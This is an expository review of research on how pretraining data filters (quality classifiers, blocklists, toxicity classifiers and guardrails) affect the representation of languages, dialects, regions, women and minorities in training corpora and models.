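Many languages have too few good examples to train their own classifier. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples from other languages could fill the gap. They trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of French, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic. The table shows the models' average accuracy, in percent, when the filters kept 10% of pages.

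| Filter's training examples | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 39.5 | 36.4 | 40.2 |
| Same language only | 40.9 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Many languages | 40.6 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Nordic languages only | 41.5 | – | – |
| Romance languages except French | 40.6 | – | – |

A filter trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples selected French text at least as well as the French filter did. Its 0.6-point lead is not meaningful, because retraining a French filter on a different random sample changed the average by 0.8 points. In Arabic, the multilingual filter's 0.5-point lead is also close to the noise.

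The multilingual filter did no better than the French one on French text. On French pages, the rankings from the filter trained on French's closest relatives matched the French filter's less closely (a rank correlation of 0.71) than the Nordic filter's did (0.88). Turki and colleagues suggest that the filter trained on related languages learned grammatical patterns of Spanish and Italian that don't fit French. But it also used a larger collection of good examples than the French and Nordic filters, which could equally explain the gap. The multilingual filter used the larger collection too, so some of its gains in Spanish and Chinese may come from better examples rather than more languages.

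The researchers can't tell what carries over between languages. It could be something like clear, informative writing, or formatting that the example collections share, such as Wikipedia's layout or the templates of instruction data. The difference hardly matters to a developer who only wants higher benchmark scores, but it matters more to someone whose website presents useful local knowledge in an unusual format, because a filter that relies on formatting could reject it.

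The threshold mattered as much as the choice of examples. Keeping 15% of French pages instead of 10% raised the average score with the multilingual filter from 40.6% to 42.1%. In Arabic, keeping 10% instead of 56% lowered the average from 37.6% to 37.0%, though the stricter filter left so little text that the model was trained on it ten times.

Tests like these are possible in few languages. *FineWeb2*, the corpus used in both studies, covers 1,868 language-script pairs, but its developers had suitable benchmarks for only 14 languages. It is therefore hardest to check whether borrowed classifiers work in the languages where they are most useful.

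### How American English becomes the default

A filter can also favor one variety of a language over another. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tested for a preference for American over British English at several stages of model development. They collected 1,813 matched pairs, such as color/colour and apartment/flat, and counted both forms in six pretraining corpora. They built a scoring method, DiAlign, that compares how often short phrases appear in American and British books. On news articles from HuffPost and the BBC, it identified the correct variety 93% of the time.

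American forms were more common in every corpus. The table shows the American share, in percent.

| Corpus | Spelling | Vocabulary | DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 86.8 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Wikipedia | 72.9 | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| C4 | 75.1 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 |

The next stage is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Eight of nine tokenizers used about 3 to 5% more tokens for British spellings than for American ones, and all nine used 13 to 19% more for British vocabulary. The tokenizer for StableLM 2, a model from a British company, cut every word in the list exactly as GPT-4's does, because its developers had reused GPT-4's token vocabulary.

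Nayeem and Rafiei then tested five models, each before and after further training, on pairs of sentences that differed only in British or American spelling. Every model gave the British version a lower probability both before and after, even when the two versions had the same number of tokens. The gap was larger after further training for all five models.

Finally, they put 600 questions to ten models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. When they asked for an answer in English, DiAlign classified 66 to 79% of the answers as American. When they asked for British English, the share fell to between 30 and 70%. GPT-4o's share fell from 79% to 45% on search questions, while StableLM 2's fell only from 74% to 70%.

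This is good evidence of a preference, but it doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the make-up of the web. None of the six corpora is an unfiltered crawl that could serve as a baseline. Wikipedia, which volunteers write and no quality classifier selects, is almost as American as C4 by DiAlign's measure, which suggests that most of the imbalance would exist without any filter. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that finding the causes would require experiments such as retraining a model on rebalanced data.

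A simpler test of what a filter does to the corpus would be to count the same word pairs just before and just after it. Even a small preference could matter. If 70% of the pages going in were American and the rest British, a filter that kept American pages 1.3 times as often would raise the American share to 75%. But a filter need not favor American pages. In the AboutMe audit, the copy of GPT-3's classifier gave American pages slightly lower scores than comparable Asian pages, although language identification removed some English pages from Asia.

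### Gaps in what models know about regions

A model's knowledge of a region matters more to the people who live there than whether it uses their spelling. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions that each require a list of facts, such as the songs nominated for an award over a period of years. Models from every family did best on questions about North and South America and worst on questions about Africa and Asia.

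Most errors came from missing knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35% from memory and 85% when it could read the Wikipedia page containing the answer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute the regional gap to training corpora with too little text about Africa and Asia, but don't test this explanation.

If filters remove a larger share of the pages about Lagos than of those about Chicago, a model sees facts about Lagos less often and should recall fewer of them. The same gap would appear if the web had fewer English pages about Lagos to begin with. Many facts about Africa and Asia may also appear mainly in other languages, and an English corpus leaves those pages out even when every classifier works perfectly.

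Differences in question difficulty may explain part of the regional ranking. All the questions come from tables in the English Wikipedia, 78% concern North America, and annotators chose subjects they considered popular. Most models scored higher on South America than on Europe, even though the English web probably has more text about Europe.

To measure the effect of a filter, a researcher would have to train two otherwise identical models on the same number of tokens from one crawl, using filtered text for one and a random sample for the other. The effect on the regional gap would be

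(N_f − A_f) − (N_u − A_u),

where N and A are the scores on questions about North America and Africa, and f and u stand for the filtered and unfiltered models. Suppose the unfiltered model scored 40% and 30%, and the filtered one 46% and 31%. The filter would have improved knowledge of both regions and still widened the gap by five points. Because both models answer the same questions, differences in difficulty mostly cancel out. Several runs of each would be necessary to rule out noise.

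A third model could be trained on filtered text with the regions restored to their original proportions. If the gap then returned to ten points, the cause of the earlier change would be the amount of text about each region rather than which pages the filter chose.

The experiments by Turki and colleagues come closest to this comparison, because they measure accuracy on Include's regional questions with and without a filter. With a filter trained on the same language, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.5% in French, from 34.9% to 37.3% in Spanish and from 34.7% to 35.2% in Chinese. This counts against the assumption that quality filters always reduce regional knowledge, though Include's questions were also among the filters' examples of good text. Stricter filtering may still reduce regional knowledge, since keeping 15% of French pages instead of 10% with the multilingual filter raised the score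 from 42.2% to 47.3%. But there is only one score per language, so the French score could rise because of questions about France even if accuracy on questions about Senegal fell.

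## Word lists and toxicity classifiers applied to text by and about minorities

Quality filters can remove a group's pages because of how its members write or what they write about. Filters for harmful text can also remove harmless pages, because some of the words people use to insult a group are also words its members use about themselves, and sex education shares much of its vocabulary with pornography.

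The simplest filter of this kind is a blocklist. The best-studied is the one used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and used to train its T5 models.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It contains "sex" and "porn" as well as racist and homophobic slurs, and a single match removes the whole page.

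Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without its blocklist. The corpus has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens without the list, and 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens with it, so the list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the others about 430. This may be partly because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, a 400-word page would have a 4% chance of removal and a 1,400-word page a 13% chance.

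The blocklist also affected the models' vocabulary. Google built T5's tokenizer from the filtered text, so it has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages the list removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, religion, gaming or infant care. The remaining 69% of removals can't all be counted as mistakes, because nobody graded the individual pages and some clusters consisted of hate speech.

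They also searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated how strongly each one went with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ].

This measure is zero if pages with the term are removed at the average rate, and positive if they are removed more often. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values, well above terms for race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues also read a small sample of removed pages, apparently 50 for "lesbian" and 50 for "gay", and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. With samples of that size, the true shares could plausibly range from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". The list therefore wrongly removed a sizeable minority of these pages, but most were the kind of text it was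 meant to catch.

The largest differences were between varieties of English. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's variety with a model that other researchers had fitted to 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages the model tagged as African American English and 32% of those it tagged as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it tagged as White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web corpora.

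### African American Language in 12 corpora

*Data Caricatures* applies the same tagger to 12 corpora. It uses the term African American Language for the variety of English that many African Americans speak, which has its own grammar. For example, "he at home" omits the "is" that mainstream English requires.

The tagger labeled 447,032 pages as African American Language in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. The list removed about 37% of the tagged pages, compared with under 8% of all pages. The 37% is close to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues found, but both studies used the same tagger, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

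The blocklist reduced the tagged share of the corpus by about a third, from 0.113% to 0.077%. Even without the blocklist, only about one page in 900 would have the tag. Most of the scarcity comes from the web itself, Common Crawl's choice of pages, or C4's other filters, one of which requires a 99% probability that the page is in English.

Among the other corpora, RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, had the highest tagged share, at about 0.18%. The share was 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu (15,907 of 1.8 billion pages). The educational filter therefore seems to have cut the tagged share about thirtyfold, a far larger effect than that of C4's blocklist. Some of this reduction is intended, since the tagged pages include many song lyrics and few lessons.

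### When the tagger is wrong

For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of African American Language trained in linguistics read about a thousand tagged texts from C4. The table shows how often they found any features of the variety.

| Tagger's probability | Pages in C4 | Native speakers found features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
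| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The tagger was wrong more often than right in every confidence band, and most often in the highest. Many of the pages it mislabeled were lists of search terms and of artists such as Lil Wayne. The tagger learned from tweets which words Black Americans use more than others do. A list of rappers' names contains many of these words and no ordinary sentences to offset them, which probably explains the high scores.

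The top band has only 120 pages, but the annotators were due to read around 100 texts from it, so the 23% is unlikely to be due to chance. The five bands hold about 60,000 pages, roughly a fifth of those tagged in C4. The more serious gap is that nobody checked the rest, which the tagger gave a probability below 0.5.

These errors affect the estimated share of African American Language in a corpus. A researcher could correct the estimate as with Olmo 3's topic shares, multiplying it by the tagger's precision and dividing by its recall. Weighted by the size of each band, precision is about 42%. If it were the same for the unchecked pages, only about 0.03% of C4 would be correctly tagged as African American Language, compared with the published 0.077%. But the tagger also misses some pages, such as mainstream articles with a few lines of dialogue in African American Language. Nobody has measured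 its recall on web pages, so the true share could be higher or lower than the published one.

The removal rate is also uncertain, because the blocklist's 37% is an average of its rates for real examples and for pages tagged by mistake. Suppose 42% of the tagged pages are real examples and 58% are mistakes. If the blocklist removed 60% of the mistaken pages, it would have removed only about 6% of the real ones, no more than its rate for mainstream English. If it removed 20% of the mistaken pages, it would have removed about 61% of the real ones.

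Two further results in *Data Caricatures* support the higher figure. The native speakers found African American Language in a larger share of the removed texts than of the kept ones, which means the list removed real examples at a higher rate than mislabeled ones. All 17 grammatical features detected by separate software also became less common after the blocklist was applied. The tagger's errors make the 37% figure unreliable, but the blocklist probably did remove African American Language disproportionately.

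Much of the remaining text represents the variety poorly. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with its features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to have a human author, and some were from company accounts imitating the style. The blocklist also removed many texts that annotators considered stereotyped, although they agreed on what counted as a stereotype no more often than expected by chance.

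### Scores from 16 filters

*Data Caricatures* also compares the scores that 16 filters for language, quality and toxicity gave to pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower average scores to pages tagged as African American Language than to pages tagged as mainstream White English. Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers that used Wikipedia as their example of good text.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it relied on pages with a tagger probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 the native speakers found the variety's features in only about 30% of such pages. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the pages tagged as African American Language were not in it, and filters were right to give low scores to some of them, such as lists of rappers. The tagged pages were also about a third shorter than the others, and AboutMe found that some filters give short pages lower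 scores.

A second test, which avoided the tagger for some of its material, included transcripts of interviews with African American speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters ranked the transcripts above the other two sources. This suggests that the filters are more sensitive to slang and unusual spelling than to grammar. But the test included no transcripts of White speakers, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two groups' speech equally. Transcripts are also rare online, so ranking them higher does little to change a corpus.

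Toxicity scores may matter less than quality scores for some kinds of minority language. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, compares a small model's prediction errors on sentences containing each slang term with the scores those sentences get from the Dolma corpus's filters. The errors of the model, OLMo, had no significant relationship with toxicity scores but did with quality scores, and were larger for terms with low quality scores. This is one of the few results here about a trained model, but it is only a correlation. A sentence with unusual spelling might get a low quality score and be hard to predict even if no filter had removed anything like it.

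### Which harm filters developers use

*What Are They Filtering Out?* surveys 55 technical reports on models from BERT (2018) to those of late 2024. Early developers mostly took text from sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia and books, and didn't look for harmful content. Later ones added word lists, toxicity classifiers, website blocklists or human reviewers. Some reports mention only a safety policy, and the survey found no description of harm filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. It concludes that developers have lost interest in filtering pretraining data for harm and rely more on later training, though a developer that doesn't describe a filter may still use one.

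The same study tests seven common filters on Common Crawl samples of about 100,000 English documents each. It identifies named people in the text and looks up their gender and origin in Wikidata. The table gives the percentage of mentions of these people that each filter removes. The study uses "postcolonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities in Western countries with roots in those colonies.

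| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
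| Quality, based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, and two of the three toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women about three or four times as often. But the removal rates were so low that the sample hardly changed. The C4 list lowered women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit had a larger effect, raising women's share to 24.7%.

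The test removes single sentences, whereas C4 removed whole pages, so C4's filter would have removed more text. Some of the difference between men and women comes from pornography. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, although it was not among their most common occupations in the sample. Whether removing those sentences is an error depends on what the developer wants to exclude.

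Some of the matches are poor. The five most frequent matches from Hatebase, a list of racist and misogynist terms, include "slave" and "married to". The five most frequent from the C4 list include "dick", and some of these are probably the name Dick, because the test used only sentences that name people.

The toxicity classifiers also differ in which sentences they flag. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but only about 36% of the sentences Dolma's classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check. A developer who replaced one with the other would therefore remove largely different text.

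Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia-based quality filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those the harm filters had flagged. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. By this measure, quality filtering slightly increases the share of toxic text, but the harm filters used to measure toxicity make mistakes, as with "married to".

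### Four filters and three guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published an audit that used sentences from Common Crawl to compare four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The filters were the C4 and Hatebase word lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic safety benchmark.

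The C4 word list agreed moderately well with two of the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (kappa 0.50 for both). Llama Guard agreed less with each of them (0.34 and 0.30). The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. A guardrail with eight billion parameters should be able to use context, so its agreement with a simple word list suggests that sexual vocabulary strongly influences its verdicts.

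The table shows the percentage of sentences flagged, according to whom they mention.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
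| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, or slightly more. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The other three filters showed little difference, and Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often because its list has few slurs against them.

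Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are not the chances that a filter would remove a sentence from the web. Calculating rates this way can show a difference between groups that a filter treats the same. For example, if a word list flagged 300 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flagged another 100 sentences about the first group and another 300 about the second, the word list's rate among flagged sentences would be 75% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it flagged 3% of all sentences about each.

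The way sentences were selected could also skew the guardrails' rates. If sentences about transgender people entered the set mostly because of sexual words, and sentences about other people mostly because of insults, a guardrail that is strict about sexual content would flag the sentences about transgender people more often. A fairer comparison would use every sentence that mentions each group, flagged or not.

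The published rates also don't quite fit this description of the set. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 77%. Some sentences must have entered the set another way, perhaps under a lower threshold for one of the classifiers.

Nearly every sentence about Central America contained a word from the C4 list, while Hatebase flagged almost none. Figures this extreme probably reflect one type of text. Sexual adverts that name nationalities would produce this pattern, but the audit doesn't break the sentences down by type. Some other regional samples are very small. The percentages for Eastern Europe, for example, are all consistent with a sample of 63 sentences.

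### What human readers would have kept

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and several systems had flagged a reviewer's praise for a character who is a drag queen.

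Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be borderline, so the 88.5% figure does not show what share of a filter's removals are mistakes. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance because both kept most sentences, and kappa was only 0.46. If both removed sentences at about the same rate, these figures imply that they agreed to remove about 9% and split on another 15%. The proportion kept therefore depends heavily on how the researchers counted the splits.

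The students' reasons show how hard it was to decide what to remove. They marked a sentence advertising webcam performers for removal because it objectified sex workers, but kept one advertising escorts in Hyderabad because removing it would make sex workers less visible. A filter trained on these labels would have trouble learning a consistent rule.

Each guardrail also flagged as unsafe between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. About two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of these filters is designed to detect. MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning to some group, which the filters are supposed to catch. But the students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged in their sample, so the filters probably missed less unsafe text than these figures suggest.

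### Discussing a harm and committing it

Many wrongly removed pages discuss something harmful without doing any harm. A page on suicide prevention uses many of the same words as one that encourages suicide. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) proposes three labels instead of the usual two, safe and toxic. A page is Safe if it has nothing to do with a given harm, Topical if it discusses the harm, and Toxic if it promotes or carries it out. Each page gets a separate label for hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. For example, a guide to recovering from anorexia is Topical for self-harm, while a forum post recommending starvation is Toxic.

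Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft prompted GPT-4o to assign these labels to a million pages from each of three sources. The table gives the results as percentages of pages.

| Source | Toxic, all | Topical, all | Toxic, sexual | Topical, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| C4 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FineWeb | 3.9 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A filter that recognized these subjects perfectly but could not distinguish discussion from harmful text would remove 14.5% of FineWeb. Only about 27% of what it removed would be Toxic.

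Judging by the last column, C4's blocklist may have removed about half of the pages that discussed sex without being explicit. Topical pages on the other four harms are about twice as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, probably because the general cleaning rules remove shops and other pages with little text. If the share of pages about sexual health and relationships had risen similarly, they would make up about 1.1% of C4, but they make up 0.5%. In FineWeb, which doesn't use the blocklist, their share nearly tripled, much like that of the other Topical pages. The estimate is rough because the sources differ in other ways and the labels contain errors.

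Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on 491 pages labelled by two experts. For Toxic pages, it had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Google's Perspective API, which scores short comments for toxicity. The prompt did well on sexual content (precision 0.89, recall 0.87) and worst on hate and violence, where its recall was 0.61. They attribute these weaker results to pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it, such as a news story about a politician's racist remark.

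They then distilled the prompt into HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter classifier small enough to run on a whole corpus. It reproduced the prompt's labels well for sexual content, but for hate and violence its precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.44. Most of the pages it wrongly labelled Toxic were again news reports. A developer who used HarmFormer to remove hate speech would therefore lose many reports of attacks on minorities and still keep more than half of the pages the prompt labelled as hateful.

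The distinction is useful for writing filtering rules, but a small classifier can't yet apply it reliably where minorities have most at stake. It works much better for separating sex education from pornography, which C4's word list does badly.

### The case for strict filtering

Strict filters remove much of what developers want to exclude. Explicit sexual pages are less than a quarter as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, and in the sample by Dodge and colleagues, most of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual. Keeping such pages would add text about lesbians, but much of it would be pornography made for other people. Adding text doesn't always improve representation, and the company accounts imitating African American Language are another example of this.

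Lighter filters leave a lot of toxic text in the data. If Toxic pages are of average length, the 3.9% of FineWeb pages in that category contain nearly 600 billion tokens, far more than all of C4. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that toxic text remains in most pretraining datasets after developers have filtered by web address and word list. Developers have so much general English text that they can lose some good pages and still have enough, and a filter that makes mistakes is quicker to build than one that takes context into account.

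This argument is strongest for plentiful text. Losing a tenth of all recipes would make little difference to a model, but a variety of English that makes up less than a thousandth of the corpus has no such surplus. A strict word list also doesn't help against harmful text that uses ordinary words. The share labeled Toxic for hate and violence was 0.2% in Common Crawl and 0.3% in C4, so C4's blocklist and other filters together did not lower it.

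Developers can also make a filter more accurate instead of stricter. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found that common lists of blocked websites wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites. It used its own list of 4.6 million websites and a score based on words in a page's address, so the words on the page did not affect the decision. *Data Caricatures* tagged 0.12% of RefinedWeb as African American Language, about the same share as in C4 without its blocklist.

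FineWeb, which also filters by web address, has explicit sexual content on 0.9% of its pages, compared with 0.5% in C4 and 2.2% in Common Crawl. Its reduction from Common Crawl is about three-quarters as large as C4's, and it has nearly three times C4's share of pages that discuss sex without being explicit. The comparison isn't exact because the three sources come from different crawls. A developer could make it exact by running both kinds of filter on the same pages, then having people read a sample of what only the word list removed.

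## What models learn when toxic or explicit material is filtered

Studies of word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly count the pages a filter removes. Other experiments compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The models could differ because the filter removed harmless material by mistake, or because removing the intended material had unexpected side effects. Most of these experiments concern intended removals. The clearest evidence about mistakes comes from an image filter.

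### Fewer women in DALL·E 2's training data

DALL·E 2 is an image generator that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Before training, OpenAI used classifiers to remove images of graphic violence and sexual content. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 OpenAI post, explains that the company set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even if the filters also removed many good ones. OpenAI reasoned that teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

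To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the filtered images and the other on the unfiltered ones. The filtered model generated less explicit content, as intended, but sometimes generated fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

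The captions changed in the same direction. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5%. That seems too small a shift to make a mostly male set of chief executives almost entirely male. The filter may have removed more images of women in some settings than in others, or OpenAI may have picked a striking example.

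OpenAI suggests two reasons for the imbalance. The original dataset may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would have removed more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each contributed, but since most of the removed images were harmless, classifier mistakes probably explain part of the loss.

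### Correcting the balance by reweighting

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its post, OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

The real method doesn't require anyone to name the groups. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image x is

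w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the cat and dog example, each dog image gets a weight of 1.5 and each cat image gets 0.75, so a dog image again counts twice as much as a cat image.

OpenAI deliberately made this classifier weak. A classifier that could learn the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, because they had all passed the filter. A weaker one learns only which broad categories, such as pictures of women, have become rarer.

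The weights brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" both to within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the weights, and its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's on the examples where OpenAI had found bias.

This is unusually direct evidence that a filter's errors changed a model's behavior. OpenAI found that most removals were mistakes, measured the change in the captions, and compared two models that differed only in their data. When it reweighted the data to restore the proportions, the model's behavior largely returned to what it had been. If something other than the missing images had caused the change, reweighting should not have reversed it. The main gaps are that OpenAI doesn't say how many pictures it compared and can't separate mistaken removals of women from correct ones.

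Reweighting also can't bring back what the filter deleted. If only a few pictures of some kind are left, the model just learns more from those few. OpenAI made the filters less selective for DALL·E 3, which increased the amount of training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

### An image filter that isn't looking for explicit content

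Filters that don't target toxic or explicit material can also remove more pictures of women. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a quality filter from DataComp, a benchmark for building datasets of captioned images. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption matches its image, and keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs that match best.

Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample and found about 11,000 images with a single face. The software labelled about 41% of these faces as female before filtering, and about 38% of those that remained afterwards. Among people under 20, however, girls and young women were more common than boys and young men, and more likely to pass the filter. The filter also removed captions mentioning gay, lesbian or transgender people at higher rates than captions mentioning most other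 groups.

Some of these removals may be correct, since some groups' pictures could have worse captions. Hong and colleagues didn't train a model on the dataset, so their audit shows only that the dataset changed.

### A controlled comparison for text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large controlled comparison for text, reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age of the text, its sources, and the filters for quality and toxicity.

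"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" tested toxicity filters that used Google's Perspective API to remove documents scoring above a cutoff of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Its quality filters used the classifier from Google's PaLM model, which compares pages with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The classifier scores the best pages near 0 and the worst near 1, and the filters removed pages above a cutoff of 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. The paper also tested C4's word list and two inverse filters, one that removed the least toxic text and one that removed the highest-quality text.

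The table shows C4 results as percentage changes from a model trained on all the text. Lower is better for toxic output, and higher is better for the last two columns. Longpre and colleagues don't report the word list's effect on question answering.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
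| Toxicity, above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| C4 word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Quality, above 0.975 | 91% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Quality, above 0.95 | 84% | +10.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
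| Quality, above 0.9 | 73% | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Quality, above 0.7 | 46% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Highest-quality text removed | 73% | +9.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |

Stricter toxicity filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it, a drawback for content moderation. The loss remained even after Longpre and colleagues trained every model further on labelled examples. It appeared mainly on the hardest tests, which used examples designed to fool classifiers. With the strictest filter, accuracy on one of these tests fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while accuracy on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%.

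Small changes in that column may be noise. The paper gives two sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4, and the two sets differ by 1.9 points on one of the four tests.

The strict filters also left less text to learn from, which could explain some of the damage to question answering, but not all of it, because removing the least toxic 8% of the text improved question answering, as did removing the lowest-quality 9%.

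### Filter accuracy and the cost of removal

Most of these results concern filtering that works as intended, but they also allow a rough comparison between a cruder filter, the word list, and a better one. The word list removed 21% of the text and reduced toxic output by 26%. The Perspective filter with a threshold of 0.7 achieved nearly the same reduction by removing 14%. Much of the extra text that the word list removed was presumably harmless.

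The experiment used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the models' output, so it can't reveal Perspective's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly scored some dialect as toxic, the filter would remove text in that dialect, the model would write less of it, and its measured toxicity would fall.

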